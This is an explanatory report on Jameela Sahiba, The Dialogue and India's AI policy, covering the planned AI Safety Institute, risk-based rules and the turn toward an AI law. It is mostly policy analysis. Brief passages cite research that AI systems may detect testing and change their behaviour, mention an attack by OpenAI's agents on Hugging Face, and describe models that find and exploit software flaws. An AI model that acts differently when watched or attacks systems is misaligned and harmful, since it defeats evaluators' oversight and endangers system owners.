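# Jameela Sahiba on AI governance and technology policy in India

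## Who Jameela Sahiba is and how India makes AI policy

Jameela Sahiba is an Indian lawyer who has led work on artificial intelligence at The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. Since 2023 the Indian government has faced four questions in The Dialogue's field: whether to set up a public institute that tests AI systems for risks, whether AI rules should be stricter where the possible harm is greater, how to protect personal data, and what online platforms must do about deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video faked by computer). Sahiba has published little under her own name. Many of the relevant positions belong to The Dialogue as an organisation, or to the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), a group of companies, universities and other bodies for which The Dialogue is the secretariat.

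### Career and published work

The fullest account of Sahiba's career is *Jameela Sahiba*, an undated contributor profile on The CapTable, an Indian business news site. Sahiba took a law degree at Symbiosis Law School in Pune, in western India. She then served as chief of staff to Amar Patnaik, then a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's Parliament. She became senior programme manager for emerging technology and AI at The Dialogue, where she also ran outreach to Parliament and government.

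Her present post is less certain. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, *Jameela Sahiba*, also lists her as senior programme manager, but the online magazine on technology and democracy already gave her that title with an article she wrote in October 2024. *India's AI Future* (Ramachandran, 2026), a January 2026 white paper from O.P. Jindal Global University, lists her as associate director of The Dialogue. This looks like a promotion and is the most recent dated evidence of her position, but it does not show whether she still held the post in late 2026.

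Two dated publications carry her name:

- On 22 October 2024 Tech Policy Press published the article by Sahiba (2024), *India’s AI Safety Institute*, on the body that India was then planning. She is its sole author.
- In January 2026 the Jindal white paper credited her as a contributor. She was one of seven members of its expert panel on AI governance and ethics.

The second credit is weak evidence of Sahiba's own views. She sat on a panel, but Ramachandran is the principal author, and the paper synthesises the discussions of two panels whose members came from law firms, Tata Sons, Salesforce and a defence research institute, among others. The list is probably incomplete. The CapTable credits her with several op-eds without naming them, and think tanks often publish reports under the names of several staff.

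### The Dialogue

Kazim Rizvi, the founding director of The Dialogue, started it in 2017 with a group he described as "a few frustrated Indians" in Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018). Like Sahiba, he had worked for a politician earlier in his career. He was in Jay Panda's office before leading communications on energy policy at the British High Commission in New Delhi.

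The Dialogue also works on subjects other than AI. SCC Online's *The Dialogue*, the introduction to a column by the think tank's staff for an Indian legal publisher, lists privacy, encryption, online safety, financial technology, e-commerce, online gaming and intermediary liability. Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of services such as social media platforms for what their users post. University of Leeds' *Professor Subhajit Basu appointed International Advisor of The Dialogue* divides the work into research, government engagement, capacity building and public outreach. In practice, a think tank of this kind writes reports, answers official consultations and briefs politicians and civil servants.

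Some of its work reaches beyond India. *Kazim Rizvi*, a speaker page from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, lists a September 2025 discussion on bringing the Global South (roughly, the world's poorer and middle-income countries) into an American-led AI alliance.

Most of these descriptions come from The Dialogue itself or from people who work with it. The Leeds notice announces a professor's appointment as The Dialogue's adviser, and SCC Online's page introduces its own columnists. The descriptions are good evidence of what The Dialogue does, but not of how much influence it has.

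### CoRE-AI and its members

The coalition CoRE-AI launched in July 2024 with over 30 members and its secretariat at the think tank The Dialogue. Dixit (2024), in *CoRE-AI*, described the members as Indian AI startups, think tanks, research organisations, universities and companies. The Hindu's *Google, Microsoft, Infosys, IIM B and Indian AI startups form new major coalition* named Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the foreign members. Its Indian examples included the IT services firm Infosys, Ashoka University, the Indian Institute of Management in Bangalore, and the startups CoRover.ai and Beatoven.ai. The coalition had more than 35 members by 30 September 2024, when the American data company SAS (2024) announced that it had joined.

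The two executive committee members Dixit identified are Suparna Singh, chief executive of the startup Frammer AI, and Sangeeta Gupta, chief strategy officer of NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. At the launch, Singh called for incentives for AI innovation, and Gupta called for conditions that would help businesses adopt AI. The coalition set up four working groups, on innovation, "DPI and AI", human-centred AI, and governance. Dixit described the DPI group as covering data protection and privacy, although in Indian policy DPI usually stands for digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems for identity and payments.

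According to BOOM's *India's CoRE-AI Coalition Unites Tech Giants And Academics To Promote Responsible AI*, one of the coalition's stated purposes was to make sure that officials hear what industry, academia and startups think about AI regulation. The Hindu reported that the coalition favoured voluntary industry guidelines and standards alongside "robust" regulatory frameworks, and a "principles-based approach" that would use risk assessments to stay flexible. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), sent a video message to the launch welcoming contributions from a wide range of players.

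A company that builds or sells AI usually does better under voluntary standards than binding ones, and under broad principles than detailed prohibitions. When CoRE-AI recommends the lighter option, its advice therefore matches the commercial interest of its largest members. The overlap is especially direct on deepfakes, because Google owns YouTube and would have to carry out any duties the government places on platforms. None of the members named in the launch coverage is a digital rights group, consumer organisation or trade union, though the full list may include some.

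That is a reason to check the coalition's conclusions against those of people with nothing to sell, but not to think them wrong, and universities with no product at stake have joined too. The reason is weaker for The Dialogue's own work, since the organisation is seven years older than the coalition, and weaker still for an article that Sahiba signed alone. Still, the biography at Tech Policy Press mentions only that The Dialogue runs a "multistakeholder initiative with 35+ members", and not that Google and Microsoft belong to it.

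Public evidence about The Dialogue's funding is limited. Neither the contributor biographies nor Dixit's report on the launch identifies its funders. A company's membership in CoRE-AI does not show that it funds the think tank.

### MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission

MeitY makes most national policy on AI. It is led by a minister, who is a politician (Ashwini Vaishnaw in January 2025), and a secretary, who heads its civil servants. It also administers India's main laws on the internet and personal data. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote a national AI strategy that prioritised healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India can set binding requirements for the firms they supervise.

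The ministry's largest AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing power, AI models, skills and safety work. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the time), according to The Hindu. Much of the early effort went into graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced in January that more than 18,000 would be available. A year later, Ramachandran put the figure at about 40,000, with a subsidy that lowered the price to around one dollar per GPU per hour, compared with more than two dollars elsewhere. The white paper still judged the total too small compared with foreign projects that use hundreds of thousands.

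Safety is a smaller part of the same programme, whose main purpose is to get more AI built and used in India. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, described safety as the mission's "seventh pillar", which is officially called Safe and Trusted AI. The planned AI Safety Institute will be part of this pillar.

The circle of people involved is fairly small. Abhishek Singh, who was chief executive of IndiaAI and an additional secretary at MeitY in January 2025, was listed a year later as a contributor to the same white paper as Sahiba. This shows that Indian officials and think-tank staff contribute to the same documents outside formal consultation, but not that Singh or Sahiba persuaded the other of anything.

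### Acts, rules, advisories and guidelines

What a think tank can achieve depends on the kind of document the government is writing. India uses four main kinds, and only the first two are binding law.

**An Act of Parliament** has the most force. A minister normally introduces a bill, both houses must pass it, and the President gives assent. An Act can create a regulator, set penalties and give people enforceable rights. Outsiders can comment if the ministry publishes a draft. Under a 2014 government policy, ministries should publish drafts for at least 30 days, but they do not always comply. Outsiders can also brief individual members, or give evidence if a parliamentary committee examines the bill. Sahiba's outreach role at The Dialogue and her experience in Patnaik's office belong to this stage. India has no Act on AI, but *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) noted in September 2026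 that the government now says the country may need one.

**Rules** supply the details of an Act. Parliament often sets the main duties in the Act and gives a ministry the power to issue rules on the rest. The rules bind people just as the Act does, but a court can strike them down if the ministry exceeds that power. An Act can have little effect until its rules are issued, which may take years. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023, but the government didn't issue the rules that put it into operation until November 2025.

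Rules are also much easier to change than an Act, because the ministry does not need a vote in Parliament beforehand. It usually publishes a draft and invites written comments, and a think tank's response can have the most influence at this stage. Changing a single definition may change which companies a duty covers. The rules for online platforms are binding, even though their full title includes the words "Intermediary Guidelines".

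**An advisory** is a notice in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them, often by giving its own reading of existing law. It creates no new legal duty, but companies can seldom ignore it safely. Under a protection known as safe harbour, an online platform is not liable for its users' posts as long as it meets certain duties. If the ministry says those duties require a new step, a platform that refuses to take it risks losing that protection should a court agree with the ministry.

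The government can issue an advisory without publishing a draft or inviting comments, so outside bodies mostly respond afterwards, through public criticism and meetings with officials. In March 2024, for example, MeitY issued an AI advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later, after heavy criticism, it dropped that demand in a second version. StudyIQ, a site for exam candidates, now lists the concerns over the advisory among the lessons for India's later AI policy.

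**Voluntary guidelines** have the least legal force. A company that departs from them breaks no law unless its conduct is already illegal. They can still influence what regulators ask for and what large customers write into contracts, and a government may later turn parts of them into rules. India's main AI framework is voluntary. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, records that MeitY set up a drafting committee in July 2025 and told it to draw on existing laws and review developments abroad. The result was MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In the foreword, Krishnan promises "consistent dialogue" between government, experts, industry and civil society. Outsiders have the most influence on such a text while the committee is drafting it, and a promise of dialogue does not oblige the ministry to publish the advice it receives or explain why it rejected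 any.

Much AI policy needs none of the four. The government can fund a programme or open an institute on its own, as it did with the IndiaAI Mission, and it then chooses whom to consult. In October 2024 MeitY began asking outside organisations what an AI safety institute should do and how it should be organised. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* describes a roundtable on the same subject that the law firm Ikigai Law held with more than 20 people from government, industry, embassies, universities and think tanks. Sahiba's article came out that October, while the ministry was still deciding what the institute would be.

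## The proposal for an Indian AI Safety Institute

Britain launched the first AI safety institute around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) recounted in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*. India had signed the Bletchley declaration but had no institute when Sahiba published her article on 22 October 2024. The article is her fullest known signed statement on any of the four policy questions.

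### Models from abroad

Sahiba began with three foreign institutes. Britain's grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which dates from April 2023. She described it as a start-up inside government with flexible staffing, and thought a public body needs that agility to keep up with AI. The American institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had brought more than 280 organisations into a consortium to develop evidence-based guidelines and standards. Singapore had given the job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, and Sahiba valued its emphasis on transparency about AI-generated content.

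Sahiba recommended that India create a structure that could adapt as AI changed, and a network of universities, companies, start-ups and civil society groups to shape scientifically rigorous standards. She borrowed this way of organising an institute from Britain. The British institute's main task is testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Mohanty and Bharadwaj noted that it had already tested five by June 2024. Sahiba made no specific proposal for India to test such models.

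Britain and the United States have both changed their institutes since Sahiba wrote. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which stayed within NIST. Its job is to agree voluntary standards with companies and test models for national security risks. Sahiba had listed bias among the problems that AI safety covers, so India now has less British work on bias to draw on.

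### Sahiba's recommendations

Her main recommendation was that India check AI safety at the application level, sector by sector. An application is the finished product people use, such as a loan-scoring tool. It runs on a model, a general system that can power thousands of applications. An application check tests whether a particular product is safe for its users, so a hospital and a bank would need different checks. Sahiba named healthcare, finance and logistics as sectors where AI was spreading quickly.

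Besides testing systems and setting standards, she wanted the institute to advise policymakers and companies on the risks of AI and to look for harms specific to India's languages, cultures and social groups. If it did this well, she thought, other countries might adopt its methods, and India could then act as a bridge between rich and developing countries. She expected the institute to be the first of its kind in the Global South.

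Sahiba based the proposal on the view that AI safety is "socio-technical", meaning that a system's safety depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on its code. She argued that trust in AI is linked to cultural, social and economic conditions, so engineers need to work with people who understand those conditions. This is a good argument against relying on technical tests alone, though it doesn't show that a country can do without them.

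Sahiba favoured a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central office sets the agenda and partner institutions do much of the work. She wanted the partners to include start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society organisations and government bodies. She also asked for good funding and for researchers to track new harms.

Sahiba's short article did not suggest a budget, say who would run the checks in each sector, explain what should happen to a product that failed, or say whether the institute should have legal powers. Among existing bodies, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, the EU's AI Office could use powers under the EU's AI Act, while the British institute had no regulatory powers. An institute without such powers depends on developers' cooperation whenever it needs more access than an ordinary customer gets.

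### A medical chatbot as an example

Suppose a company offers a health chatbot in Marathi, the main language of the state of Maharashtra, to people who live far from a clinic. The company pays for access to a large American model instead of training its own. It tells the model to discuss only health and connects it to a library of medical advice.

An application check would start with real questions from patients, including dialect words and Marathi typed in English letters. Doctors who speak Marathi would grade the answers and compare them with answers to the same questions in English. They might find that the chatbot tells an English speaker with chest pain to go to hospital, but misreads a Marathi phrase for the same pain as indigestion and suggests an antacid. They could also ask whether patients put off seeing a doctor because an answer sounded confident. A general test of the underlying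 model in English would miss these problems.

Suppose the same model can also find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The doctors would never see that ability, because they ask about symptoms and the chatbot refuses other subjects. The chatbot could pass every check while someone used the same model, through a different product, to break into a hospital's records. Specialists have to test the model itself to find the ability. They might give it a practice network to attack, switch off its usual refusals and measure how far it gets.

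Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, used farming to make a similar point about applications. A crop-advice system trained to be right on average may fail in extreme conditions, and a confidently wrong forecast can do a small farmer more harm than a tentative one. Ray also described a problem with testing both products and models. AI systems may detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to research cited in an October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report.

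### The Carnegie India proposals

Two earlier essays from Carnegie India, the Carnegie Endowment's centre in New Delhi, took different approaches. In June 2024, Amlan Mohanty and Tejas Bharadwaj argued that India should have an institute but left most of its design open. They wrote that an institute would give the government technical expertise and keep India involved in international talks on AI safety. They also expected companies to support it, because a national ability to test AI could help prevent burdensome regulation and make it easier to sell across borders. They asked the government to hold a discussion with the main interested groups.

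In September 2024 Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, reported in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* that some people in industry feared "yet another bureaucracy for regulation". Others asked whether India was considering an institute only because Western governments wanted one. Chaudhuri questioned why India should follow any foreign model and suggested that the new body need not be called an institute.

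Chaudhuri proposed basing the institute at a leading technology university or at an incubator for socially useful projects. The institute would offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on agriculture, water or health, including visitors from countries such as Kenya and Nauru. They could adapt open-source language models with data collected in India and similar countries. Ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

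Sahiba and Chaudhuri both started from the uses of AI, but her institute would mainly check products, while his would mainly help people build them. His design addresses the fear of bureaucracy, and companies may share more with a body that has no part in regulation. But an organisation that helped develop a crop-advice system would be poorly placed to judge its safety. Sahiba's institute would be more independent of developers, although her plan to bring companies in as partners would create a milder conflict of interest. None of the three proposals explained how India would test a frontier model.

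### What India built

Vaishnaw, the MeitY minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, three months after Sahiba's article appeared. Ray mistakenly dates the launch to March 2024. The government approved the wider IndiaAI Mission that month, according to its announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025).

Like Sahiba's proposal, the government's plan had a hub-and-spoke structure, with universities and private partners taking on projects, and called for research based on Indian data and suited to the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. These similarities don't establish that her article influenced the decision, because MeitY was consulting many organisations at the time and she wrote about hub and spoke as though readers already knew of the idea.

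Some of the work is older than the institute. The government had chosen its first eight safety projects by 17 October 2024, according to NDTV's *Safe And Trusted Ai Pillar*, five days before Sahiba's article came out. The Press Information Bureau listed them with their partners:

- Machine unlearning, which makes a model forget particular training data without full retraining (IIT Jodhpur, one of the Indian Institutes of Technology).
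- Synthetic data, meaning artificial data that can stand in for real records (IIT Roorkee).
- Ways to reduce bias (NIT Raipur).
- Explainable AI, which helps people see why a system reached a result (the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune, with a private company).
- Privacy protection (IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the government's Telecom Engineering Centre).
- Ethical certification, using a tool called Nishpaksh (IIIT Delhi and the Telecom Engineering Centre).
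- Auditing of algorithms, using a tool called Parakh (Civic Data Labs).
- Tests of how well organisations govern their AI (Amrita Vidyapeetham, a university, and the Telecom Engineering Centre).

Universities and technical institutes hold seven of the eight projects. Most are general tools that could support the checks Sahiba wanted but are not themselves a framework for healthcare or finance.

A second call for proposals opened in December 2024 and drew more than 400 from universities, start-ups, research organisations and civil society. The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025 that five had been selected, bringing the total to 13 projects. Nadkarni (2026) noted in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the total was still 13 when the government reported to Parliament in late July 2026. At that time, the projects covered bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection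 and risk assessment.

Interest was clearly not lacking, but a shortage of money may have kept the number of projects down. In March 2026 the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the IndiaAI Mission's budget in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The Safe and Trusted AI pillar had ₹20.46 crore over five years (roughly 2.5 million US dollars), about 0.2% of the mission's total. Computing power had ₹4,563.36 crore, and even overheads and contingency had five times as much as safety. If the whole safety budget went to the 13 projects, each would get an average of about ₹1.6 crore (some 190,000 dollars). The committee's table gives no separate figure for the institute, but on these numbers India has not followed Sahiba's advice to fund it well.

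It is unclear whether the institute fully exists. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. But on 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said the mission would add to the 13 projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) had treated the institute as something India still lacked. Most likely, India had funded projects under the institute's name by October 2026 but had not formally set up the central office.

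There is also little public output to judge. At the same event as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. Sahiba's application checks would need many benchmarks in many languages.

### Should India test frontier models?

The main objection to Sahiba's approach is that checks on applications leave the dangerous abilities of the underlying models unexamined. The usual reply is that India uses far more advanced AI than it builds, so it should concentrate on how people use it. MeitY officials made this argument in September 2026, when reporters asked whether India should slow its AI work. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they said, adding that India had always aimed at applications and models that work for its own people (Business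 Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026).

The officials' description of India as behind the frontier seems fair, though India does build models. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had picked 20 proposals for Indian models to support, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). They included a model from the company Sarvam AI with 105 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Another developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, launched its Chariot-1 models under the same programme in November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

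It answers only part of the objection, though. Being behind the frontier is a reason not to pause Indian research, but it does not protect an Indian bank or hospital from an attack using a foreign model. A country that relies on foreign models also has more reason to find out what they can do.

Balaraman Ravindran, an AI professor at IIT Madras, has argued both sides of this. He chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at the summit India hosted in February 2026. In a June podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he defended the summit's broader focus against the complaint that it had neglected frontier risks. He said that AI could improve basic healthcare, education and public services in poorer countries, and that opening the discussion with a tiny chance of human extinction would have been the wrong way to frame it.

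But he also said that people had not expected models to become able to find and exploit software flaws on their own. India would have to rely on other countries' frontier models to find flaws in its own software, because its developers had concentrated on other uses. He also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because some already seemed to have significant abilities of this kind. He wanted India to work out quickly how to use existing frontier models safely, and to patch its software before attackers found the flaws.

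Others in India raised similar concerns during 2026. In August, the Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) described frontier AI as a systemic risk and called for stronger evaluation in India. In October, Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence of a dire need for regulation and guardrails. In December, MeitY cited developments in advanced models when its consultation paper on AI was delayed, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

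MeitY officials gave another answer in September, saying that companies must already report cyber incidents, including those that AI agents cause, and that the ministry was tightening the rules. Reporting helps after an attack, but it doesn't show beforehand what a new model can do.

The better defence of Sahiba's priorities is practical. About 2.5 million dollars over five years won't pay for a copy of the British institute, and the companies that make frontier models have little obligation to give India early access. India could ask other countries for their test results, but it was not among the ten countries that, with the EU, agreed in May 2024 to build a network of safety institutes. It would be cheaper to test foreign frontier models on the things other institutes are least likely to cover, such as whether their safeguards hold in Marathi or Tamil and whether the models can break into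 software that Indian hospitals use. Ravindran said developing countries lack the datasets and benchmarks to test frontier models in their own conditions. His working group planned a shared collection of such resources, the Trusted AI Commons, but it did not get enough money to develop new ones.

Sahiba wrote in her article that the institute should not be *limited* to safety testing, which assumes it would do some. The objection therefore applies to her order of priorities, which was easier to defend in October 2024 than now. She has no known signed statement on the frontier models of 2026, so it is unclear whether she would still put applications first.

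## Risk-based rules and the question of an AI law

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm. A spam filter might face no special rules, while a company selling software that reads cancer scans might have to test it and keep records. Few people in the Indian debate object to this principle, but they disagree about how to sort AI systems by risk and whether the rules should be binding.

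### Three ways to sort AI by risk

Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru develops a system that scores loan applicants on their income, phone bills, schooling and past repayments. A lender buys it and becomes the "deployer", the organisation that puts an AI system to use. The lender refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off, including a tailor who wants to buy a second sewing machine.

Under a law like the European Union's AI Act, most of the rules would depend on how the system is used. The Act applies across all industries, as MediaNama's *From Brussels to New Delhi* explains, and sorts uses into four levels. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and treats others, such as creditworthiness checks, as high-risk. Chatbots mostly have to make clear that they are AI, and spam filters carry almost no duties. The loan system would be high-risk, so the start-up would have to examine its training data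 for bias, document how the system works and make sure a person could overrule it. The lender would have to keep records, put a trained person in charge and tell the tailor that AI had helped to decide her case. She could then ask for an explanation.

A government can also base rules on the size or abilities of the underlying model, and the EU Act does this too. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then test it for serious dangers and report incidents. A loan scorer may be a small statistical model far below that threshold, so these rules would not cover it. If the start-up had built it on a frontier model, that model's developer would have duties, but tests for dangers such as cyberattacks would not show whether the loan scorer treats tailors fairly.

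India has mostly left AI regulation to each sector's regulator. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises lenders and understands lending. According to Nadkarni, it published draft guidance in June 2026 on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The RBI could order the lender to test its scores. It would have less power over the start-up, which may not need an RBI licence, and would usually have to act through the lender's contract with it. If the start-up sold a version of its scoring tool to landlords for choosing tenants, no comparable regulator would check it.

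### The paper Sahiba co-wrote

Sahiba has no known statement of her own on risk tiers or an Indian AI law. The closest thing is *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues, 2023), a 70-page paper that she wrote with three colleagues at The Dialogue a year before her article on the safety institute. It discusses who should be responsible for what. The first author was Kamesh Shekar, who then managed The Dialogue's programme on privacy and data governance. The views belong to all four, so no single passage is evidence of what Sahiba thinks.

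The four argued that governments put too much of the burden on AI developers. They compared AI to a cooking gas cylinder, which can cause an accident if handled carelessly, even when it is well made. They also separated an AI system's "impact", such as its error rate, from the "harm" that follows when someone acts on its output. For example, if a system scores graduates of certain colleges too low, the low score is an impact, and a loan refused because of it is a harm. The paper cites reports of lending platforms that quoted higher interest rates to people from colleges serving historically disadvantaged groups.

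Shekar and colleagues divided the duties among three groups:

- **Developers** should consult the people whom a system will affect, look for bias in the data, attack their own system to find its weaknesses, and build in explanations and points where a human must decide. They should also give deployers a guide to the problems they found.
- **Deployers** should review outputs before acting on them, let staff overrule the system, compare its results across social groups, arrange regular audits and put right any harm, including by paying compensation.
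- **The "impact population"**, meaning users and anyone else the system affects, should learn about its limits, be careful with personal data and check information before passing it on.

The duties of developers and deployers are sensible, but those of the impact population are much less convincing. The paper suggests that ordinary people keep up with AI through research papers, conferences and webinars, although it asks companies and the government to help. The tailor may not know that software scored her, and reading about AI would not let her see the score.

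Most of this would be voluntary at first. The four pointed out that data protection law, consumer law and the RBI's licensing rules would bind AI companies anyway. They also wanted independent audits and a low-cost accreditation scheme that would give responsible companies a competitive advantage. They called a single AI regulation for India ideal "in the long term", but wanted ministries and regulators to coordinate first, because each might otherwise interpret the same principle differently. They did not say which duties the eventual regulation should make compulsory.

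They described EU-style tiers favourably, as a flexible system that lets regulators fit new uses into existing categories, but did not propose them for India. They wanted each Indian regulator to adapt common principles to its own sector. Sahiba's later call for sector-by-sector safety checks on applications is consistent with this.

Shifting attention from developers to deployers suits companies that sell AI. One of the paper's four outside reviewers was a vice-president of SAS, which joined CoRE-AI the following year. But the paper came out before the coalition existed and gives developers a long list of duties, so it doesn't read like industry advocacy.

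The Dialogue's other work on responsible AI also concentrates on putting principles into practice. IGF (2023) listed a launch event at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum for a report with recommendations based on participants' experience of applying human-centred AI principles. Shekar was the rapporteur, and a policy manager from Meta moderated. Rizvi later wrote in *The complexity and impact of AI* that CoRE-AI would build a shared store of knowledge about developing and using AI responsibly, a task that needs no new law. Rizvi runs The Dialogue but signed the article in a personal capacity.

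### From permission to voluntary guidelines

India first tried to control risky AI models with an advisory on 1 March 2024, which demanded MeitY's "explicit permission" for "unreliable" models (Sinha, 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*). Unreliability is a poor measure of risk. All large language models make mistakes, so a poetry app and a medical advice app could both have needed permission. But a loan-scoring model can predict repayment reliably on average and still be unfair to one community.

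MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, according to *MeitY advisory*, a summary by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan. In the new version, MeitY asked platforms to label unreliable models instead of seeking permission. Another law firm, AZB & Partners (2025), attributed the change to pushback from industry and described the replacement as non-binding. According to *India's foray into regulating AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the new version had eased fears of over-regulation.

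In spring 2026 MeitY consulted on draft rules that would make intermediaries follow its advisories as part of their legal duties, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). A platform that refused could lose safe harbour. MeitY would have to put each advisory in writing and state its legal basis. Comments closed on 7 May, and the rules were still a draft in July. If the rules take effect, a platform would find it much harder to ignore a demand like the one of March 2024.

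The government moved more slowly on its general framework. A sub-committee began work in 2023, and MeitY published the sub-committee's draft report in January 2025. The draft recommended looking at the whole life of an AI system and at everyone involved, from developers to users. Shekar and colleagues had taken the same approach, but they had adapted their life cycle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the American standards body NIST, and the sub-committee could easily have found the idea there too. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft. No published response from The Dialogue is known.

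A new committee then wrote the AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. Their seven principles come from an RBI committee's report on AI in finance:

1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People first.
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity.
5. Accountability.
6. Understandable by design.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability.

The third, and most contentious, is that India should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. The committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. Sector regulators would govern the uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

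The committee wanted voluntary safeguards to increase with risk. A low-risk product might need only a public report and a way to complain, while one used in health or finance might need more. Liability would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and how careful the company had been. Some voluntary measures might later become compulsory. The advisory of 1 March 2024 had required approval, but the committee told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. The Press Information Bureau repeated this advice in a February 2026 summary.

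Little would change for the tailor. The RBI would keep supervising the lender, and the committee would encourage the start-up to publish a report on the system's risks, but she would gain no new legal right. The committee also noted the RBI panel's advice to be "tolerant" of a financial firm's first or one-off AI error. That is reasonable for one bad chatbot answer, but a single error in a loan scorer could lead to thousands of refusals before anyone noticed.

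The Guidelines also lack a list of high-risk uses. The committee named six broad kinds of risk, from malicious use to threats to national security, and recommended that India develop its own classification based on evidence of actual harm. Yet in December 2025 a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The same statement, published by the Press Information Bureau as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), also says that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies and rely on existing laws. Prasada's claim was too strong, because the Guidelines are voluntary.

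### The turn towards a law

Prasada also told Parliament that India did not need a general AI law at that stage. In April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a high-level body to coordinate ministries, much as the Guidelines had recommended. In June, within seven months of Prasada's statement, it signalled that a new law might follow. The RBI was already acting on its own, and gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI.

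In early July, MeitY secretary S. Krishnan said that existing laws had met the first challenges of AI but that India might need a dedicated law as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July the government announced that drafting would begin. Nadkarni noted that the law's form, scope and relationship to existing legislation were still undecided.

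On 8 October Vaishnaw promised to publish a paper for public consultation within a month, covering safety, deepfakes and harm to users (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). It would also cover skills and inclusion (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). On 23 October the minister said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The consultation paper was late. The Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that MeitY attributed the delay to advanced models, and that it came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

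Shekar and colleagues recommended this order, coordination first and a law later, in 2023. This isn't evidence that they influenced it, because they took the idea of a single AI regulation from the government's own statements that year. The new law may also differ from what they had in mind. If its drafters are worried mainly about advanced models, they may base duties on a model's abilities, whereas the 2023 paper divided duties by each party's role.

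### Rights under voluntary rules

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, thought the Guidelines amounted to industry self-regulation. Sinha (2025), in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, called them "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. The committee had blamed poor enforcement of existing laws, but Sinha thought it offered nothing of substance to improve enforcement.

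Shefali Malhotra, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, was a little more hopeful. In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, Malhotra (2025) argued that voluntary commitments might succeed under five conditions: a competitive market, innovation with a social purpose, broad risk assessment, independent audits and a way for people to get redress. India already falls short on competition, since a study by its competition authority found that a handful of large companies dominate several levels of the AI market. Malhotra also objected that the Guidelines leave deployers to handle complaints. In the tailor's case, the lender would judge a complaint about its own decision.

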